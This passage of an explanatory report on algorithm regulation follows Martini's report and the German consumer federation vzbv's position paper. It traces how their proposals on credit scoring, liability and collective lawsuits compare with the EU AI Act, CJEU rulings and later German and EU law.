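Many people do not sue over a violation that does them little harm, even if it affects thousands of others. Martini therefore wants to let others act against such violations (pp. 37–38).

Competitors could send a formal warning letter (*Abmahnung*) demanding that a company stop an unlawful practice. They often have the expertise to recognise such practices and a financial interest in ending them. But some German law firms have made a business of sending these letters, so Martini would cap the costs they can recover at fixed amounts.

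Under Martini's proposal, consumer associations could sue over unlawful algorithmic decisions without waiting for an individual victim. He would limit this right to registered non-profit associations that have passed a check. Article 80 of the GDPR expressly provides for lawsuits by associations, but the legal position was uncertain. In April 2019 the Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the earlier data protection directive ruled out a German provision that allowed such lawsuits (p. 76).

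Martini suggests a state-supported arbitration service for people who want to settle a dispute without a trial. Germany already has one for passengers on public transport.

### A suspicious credit score

The table of sample cases has no column for credit scoring. The closest example is software that selects job applicants, to which Martini applies every instrument except prior approval and strict liability. The following hypothetical case assumes that credit agencies would have the same duties.

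A consumer association hears from people in immigrant families who have always paid their bills but have low credit scores. It collects 300 credit reports and finds that people in certain districts have lower scores than others with similar payment records. The sample is too small to prove anything. The credit agency's own tests and its risk manager's work should have revealed the pattern, but the association cannot see either.

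The association asks the data protection authority for a test. It submits the 300 reports as signs of an unlawful practice and explains that it cannot bring a well-founded lawsuit without knowing how the formula uses addresses. If the authority refuses, the association can enforce its request.

The authority calls in the support unit, whose experts use the test interface to enter pairs of invented files that are identical except for the address. They find that an address in one of these districts lowers the score considerably. They also examine whether the address helps to predict default, as Martini's validity rule requires. If it does not, the agency has broken that rule and the authority can act.

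If the address does predict default, the legal question is harder. The association must argue that using the address indirectly disadvantages people because of their ethnic origin, and the agency will reply that it has a legitimate business reason for using it. The data protection authority may hesitate to decide this because, according to Martini, it lacks expertise in equal treatment law. The association can itself sue to make the agency stop using the address.

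One of the people affected also sues for damages, because a landlord rejected him over his score and he had to rent a more expensive flat. He can use the test results to show that an impermissible factor probably went into his score, provided the court agrees that the factor is impermissible. The agency then has to respond, and it might use its logs to show that he had two unpaid bills and would have received almost the same score at any other address. Without adequate logs, this defence is likely to fail.

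It could also try to prove that it had supervised the system adequately. If it had run all the required tests and they had missed the problem, he might get nothing even though the score was unlawful. Strict liability would help him, but Martini does not extend it to the loss of a flat.

If he wins, the judgment applies only to him and the agency. In the 2017 article, Martini suggested that civil courts could also prohibit an unlawful practice for everyone affected, but the report mentions this idea only in passing (p. 76). Other tenants would therefore depend on the association's lawsuit to change the formula, and each would still have to claim their own losses.

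## How did the federation use the report, and what has become law?

vzbv's position paper, published on 2 May 2019, names Martini's report and the one by Krafft and Zweig as its two commissioned sources (p. 8). More than a dozen of its footnotes cite Martini, so there is little doubt about what the federation took from him.

### What vzbv adopted

In 2017 the federation had no finished test for deciding which systems needed control. In the position paper, it added Martini's criterion of fundamental-rights sensitivity to its own earlier criteria, such as the operator's power and the number of people affected (p. 9). It also wanted lawmakers to list relevant and irrelevant applications, as he had suggested. But it recognized that an update or a new use could make a system on the irrelevant list risky. If there were good reason to suspect this, the operator would have to write an impact assessment,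 and the system could then be reclassified as relevant.

The duties would increase with the risk. The operator of a relatively low-risk system might only have to publish an impact assessment and let the authority test the system from outside. For riskier systems, the authority could examine the training data, recalculate the operator's statistics or audit the code (pp. 10–11). vzbv based these steps mainly on Krafft and Zweig, but took the idea of giving operators credit for their own precautions from Martini.

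vzbv was more specific than Martini about the contents of a published impact assessment. The operator would have to state which data it had used for training, what the system was optimising and how often it made mistakes, including the error rates for particular groups (p. 13). This is a useful addition, because a low average error rate can hide a much higher one for a small group.

The federation also adopted the labelling duty, giving the example of voice assistants whose telephone calls are so convincing that many people don't notice they are talking to a machine (p. 14). It quoted Martini's wording for the support unit (p. 23). It asked for test interfaces only for the authorities, not for itself. Consumer representatives would instead sit on advisory boards attached to the bodies that inspect the systems (p. 24).

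Martini suggested adding at least some sensitive fields to the General Equal Treatment Act, but vzbv was more cautious. It shared his worry about abusive compensation claims and concluded that the authorities should first enforce the existing act (p. 20).

vzbv's demands on reasons for individual decisions went further than Martini's. It wanted operators to be required to disclose the data behind a decision and the weight of each item (p. 15). It also recommended "counterfactual explanations", which tell people what would have had to be different for them to get another result.

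### Should Article 22 cover the bank clerk?

vzbv wanted to extend Article 22 to decisions based "predominantly" on automated processing (pp. 20–21). It pointed to guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, which require the human involved to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In vzbv's view, bank employees who decide on loans hardly ever have that authority. It was nevertheless unclear whether their decisions fell under Article 22, and an express extension would have settled the matter.

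Martini saw the appeal of this but considered a wider ban too crude, and preferred his quality standards for the models (p. 20). He accepted bans in particular fields, however, and cited a draft EU regulation that would have restricted profiling based on communications metadata, such as the sender's location.

Article 22's exceptions for contracts and consent come with a right to human review, so his objection is weaker than it would be if the article were a plain ban. For many loans, vzbv's extension would have led to a review by someone with real authority, not to a ban on scoring. Martini's standards would improve the model for everyone but would not give individual applicants that review. The two proposals are compatible, and vzbv asked for both.

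### Strict liability for all relevant systems

The larger disagreement was over damages. Martini would impose strict liability only where a system threatened especially severe harm, above all to life and limb. vzbv wanted it for operators of all relevant systems (pp. 26–27).

Its first reason was that injured people can hardly ever prove what went wrong inside the software. vzbv also compared self-learning systems to animals, whose keepers are liable under German law because nobody can fully control an animal. Finally, it argued that interests other than physical safety should count, and that people's freedom from total surveillance, which facial recognition can threaten, is important enough to justify strict liability.

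Martini's easier rules on proof would still let operators argue in their defence that they had supervised their systems properly. If a careful operator's system caused damage, the victim would therefore usually bear the loss under Martini's rule, while the operator would under vzbv's.

vzbv's wording does not quite fit its own examples, however. The operator would be liable for damage that occurs when the *consumer* uses the system as intended. This suits a care robot or a smart heating system. But the first example in the paper is a person who has to take out a more expensive loan after a wrong credit assessment, and in that case the bank uses the system. Strict liability would also leave the applicant to prove causation, in other words that a correct assessment would have led to the cheaper loan.

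vzbv added two demands for harm that is hard to sue over: compensation for non-material damage, for instance from a degrading score, and collective lawsuits for small losses spread over many people.

### The Data Ethics Commission and the industry's reply

In June 2019 the federation published an English summary of its position for readers outside Germany. The summary lists the same seven demands as the German paper, including strict liability, and cites Martini's report in a footnote. It refers to the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights where the German paper refers to the General Equal Treatment Act.

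The federal government's Data Ethics Commission followed with an opinion dated 23 October 2019. Like Martini, the federation was a member of the commission (vzbv 2020). According to Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* ("Final report of the Data Ethics Commission"), the opinion has 240 pages and 75 recommendations. It sorts algorithmic systems into five levels by their potential for harm and recommends a full or partial ban at the highest level. It also proposes a national "competence centre for algorithmic systems".

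The competence centre resembles Martini's support unit, but the five levels look more like Krafft and Zweig's five classes than his three ratings. Martini and vzbv both took part, so some influence is likely. But other members brought their own ideas, and the similarities do not show who proposed what.

The federation quickly used the opinion. In *Handlungsempfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020) ("Recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission"), vzbv derived a list of tasks for the German government to tackle at both national and European level. vzbv (2019) published a similar list for the European legislator. The federation later submitted a statement to the Bundestag's digital affairs committee for a hearing on 15 May 2024 about Germany's leeway in implementing the EU's AI Act.

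Bitkom (2019), the association of German digital companies, objected on the day the Data Ethics Commission's opinion appeared. It warned of a "mania for regulation" and said the proposals on algorithms went too far, although it welcomed a broad debate on data ethics. In a longer statement the following April, Bitkom (2020) called the opinion an important contribution. Both texts respond to the Commission, so the objection applies to Martini's report only where it overlaps with the opinion. Martini had himself rejected a general approval procedure as excessive.

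The European Commission's February 2020 White Paper on artificial intelligence mentions the five-level scheme from the German Data Ethics Commission's opinion. This is a documented link between the German debate and the later AI Act, but not a direct link to Martini.

### What Germany could do by itself

Much of the programme needed EU legislation in any case. Martini explains that the GDPR is meant to harmonise data protection fully (pp. 68–76). A member state may add its own rules only where the regulation clearly allows it. He divides the proposals roughly as follows:

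| Proposal | Who can legislate | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, information and reasons | EU | The GDPR lets member states restrict these duties but not extend them |
| Broader impact assessment | Mainly EU | Germany could add assessments only for effects outside data protection |
| Risk management and logging | EU | The GDPR already regulates how operators must organise data processing |
| Approval before use | EU as a general rule | Germany can act to protect health or road safety, for example |
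| Wider equal treatment act | Germany | EU directives leave room, and the act concerns the result of a decision, not the data processing |
| Liability and lawsuits | Germany | These rules are not data protection law in the classic sense |
| Support unit | Germany | Existing authorities keep their powers |
| "Comply or explain" code | EU | The GDPR prescribes the permitted forms of self-regulation |

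Martini also preferred EU rules because, if Germany acted alone, digital companies might settle in member states with weaker rules, and German consumers would find it harder to enforce their rights (p. 69).

Martini saw a legal difficulty with a broad impact assessment even at EU level, because the EU's power over data protection may not cover harm to health or property (pp. 71–72). To solve this, he proposed using the EU's power to harmonise the internal market. The EU later based the AI Act on both powers.

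### The AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few practices, such as certain forms of social scoring, and sets extensive requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include software for credit scoring, recruitment, school admissions, policing, and pricing life and health insurance. The Act sets few or no requirements for other systems.

This broadly matches Martini's combination of sectors and risk levels, but his list included car liability insurance and voice assistants, which are not high-risk uses under the Act. The Act covers only AI systems, which infer from their input how to produce a result. It does not cover a scoring table that experts have written entirely by hand, although such a table can do the same damage to an applicant.

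Under the Act, a provider can decide for itself that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Martini's proposal also allowed operators to get a lower rating, but only if the authority confirmed it. The Act's exception does not cover systems that profile people, so it should not help a credit agency.

Many of the duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, control of the training data, logs and accuracy requirements, resemble those Martini proposed. Most of these duties apply to the provider that develops the system, whereas Martini concentrated on the operator. For most of the listed uses, the provider itself checks whether it meets the requirements. Predictive policing therefore does not need the official approval that he had wanted in principle.

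The duty to inform people matches his proposal well. Anyone who uses a listed high-risk system to make *or help make* a decision about a person must tell that person. Providers must also ensure that people know when they are talking to a machine, as vzbv had demanded for telephone assistants.

The Act only partly requires impact assessments to be published. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must assess the effects on fundamental rights and report the results to the authority. Public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database, but a bank does not have to publish anything.

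Inspectors can access documents and training data, if necessary through a technical interface. They can also access the source code, but under stricter conditions. These powers come close to the test interface Martini proposed, though operators do not have to keep one permanently available. Consumer associations can complain to the authority but, unlike in his proposal, cannot force it to carry out a test.

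Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that the rules for listed uses such as credit scoring would apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. In December 2026, the parts of the Act closest to Martini's proposals therefore still give little help to a rejected loan applicant.

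### Germany's supervisory authority

Member states had to name their supervisory authorities by August 2025, and Germany missed the deadline. In February 2026 the federal cabinet approved a bill that gives the main role to the Federal Network Agency (*Bundesnetzagentur*), which regulates telecommunications and energy networks. The financial regulator BaFin would supervise AI in the financial services it already oversees. A coordination and competence centre at the Federal Network Agency would support other authorities with technical expertise.

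The competence centre closely resembles Martini's support unit. The rest of the bill moves further towards central supervision than he wanted, since he had called a separate authority neither useful nor promising (p. 75). But the bill avoids his main legal objection, because the data protection authorities keep their powers under the GDPR. If a credit score looks suspicious, two authorities may therefore be responsible for the same software.

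### The Court of Justice on credit scores

The biggest change for loan applicants came from the courts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. A court in Wiesbaden asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the score itself was an automated decision.

The Court of Justice said yes on 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the credit agency could say that it had made no decision, and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

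Martini had read the law differently, treating the score as mere preparation for the lender's decision. The judgment closes much of the gap he described, in roughly the way vzbv had proposed. It does not help applicants if the lender gives the score little weight, and they still cannot see how much weight it had.

A second judgment, on 27 February 2025 (C-203/22), concerned an Austrian customer. After an automated credit check, a mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing about ten euros a month. The Court of Justice held that Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of how the company actually used their data to reach the result. A complex formula is not enough. Telling the person how different data would have changed the result may be enough, and this is essentially vzbv's counterfactual explanation.

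If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Martini had proposed a similar procedure to protect secrets during inspections. He had not found a general right to an explanation in the GDPR, but for automated decisions the law now gives people much of what he wanted to add.

The AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation for decisions that software only assists, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is limited to listed high-risk uses with significant adverse effects, so it will probably matter little in practice until the rules on high-risk systems apply.

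### German scoring law

The German rule on scoring requires a valid method and prohibits scores based only on address data. The judgment on SCHUFA left the German court to decide whether this rule was compatible with the GDPR. Martini had already said in 2019 that it was not.

In February 2024 the federal cabinet approved a replacement. It would have banned such scores from using addresses, names, social network data and bank account payments. Living in Neukölln could not have lowered a person's score, however well it predicted default. The Bundestag did not pass the bill before its term ended early in 2025.

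An EU directive on consumer credit, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers rights when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. They can ask for an explanation, give their own view and have a human review the assessment and the decision. This goes beyond Martini's proposals, which gave applicants no right to have a score reconsidered after a clerk had decided. But the directive covers only consumer credit, not flats or jobs, and it does not create the rule on statistical validity that he wanted for all profiling.

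### Who pays for the damage?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. If the technology is so complex that the victim has excessive difficulty proving a defect or its cause, a court can presume it. The German cabinet approved a bill to implement the directive in December 2025. Germany generally cannot adopt stricter or weaker rules than the directive's.

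For a person injured by a care robot, the directive comes close to Martini's proposal, except that it makes the manufacturer liable rather than the operator. It also meets vzbv's demand that product liability cover software and make claims easier to prove. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it does not help a tenant who loses a flat because of a wrong score.

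The European Commission had proposed a second law for such cases, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. Under it, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presumed a causal link between a company's fault and the system's output. This was the closest EU counterpart to Martini's rules on proof. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year.

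The GDPR fills part of the gap. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that people can claim for non-material damage even if it is not serious (C-300/21), and that a company which has broken the regulation must prove it was not at fault (C-667/21). Claimants still have to show that they suffered damage and that the breach caused it. This gives them less help than the easier burden of proof Martini proposed, and much less than the strict liability vzbv wanted.

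### Lawsuits by associations

The law has gone further than Martini on collective action. In April 2022, the Court of Justice largely ended the uncertainty he had reported about lawsuits over data protection violations. It ruled, in a case vzbv had brought against Facebook's Irish subsidiary (C-319/20), that associations may sue without a mandate from an individual victim if national law provides for it, as German law does.

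Since October 2023, German consumer associations have also been able to sue for compensation on behalf of consumers who join the case through a public register. The association must show that at least 50 people may be affected. This right goes beyond the lawsuits proposed in Martini's report, which would mainly have stopped unlawful practices, and it meets vzbv's demand for collective action over small losses.

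However, the claims must be essentially similar. This is easy to show if a company has charged thousands of customers the same unlawful fee. It is much harder for people with wrong credit scores, because one may have lost a flat, another may have paid more for a loan, and a third might have been turned down even with a correct score.
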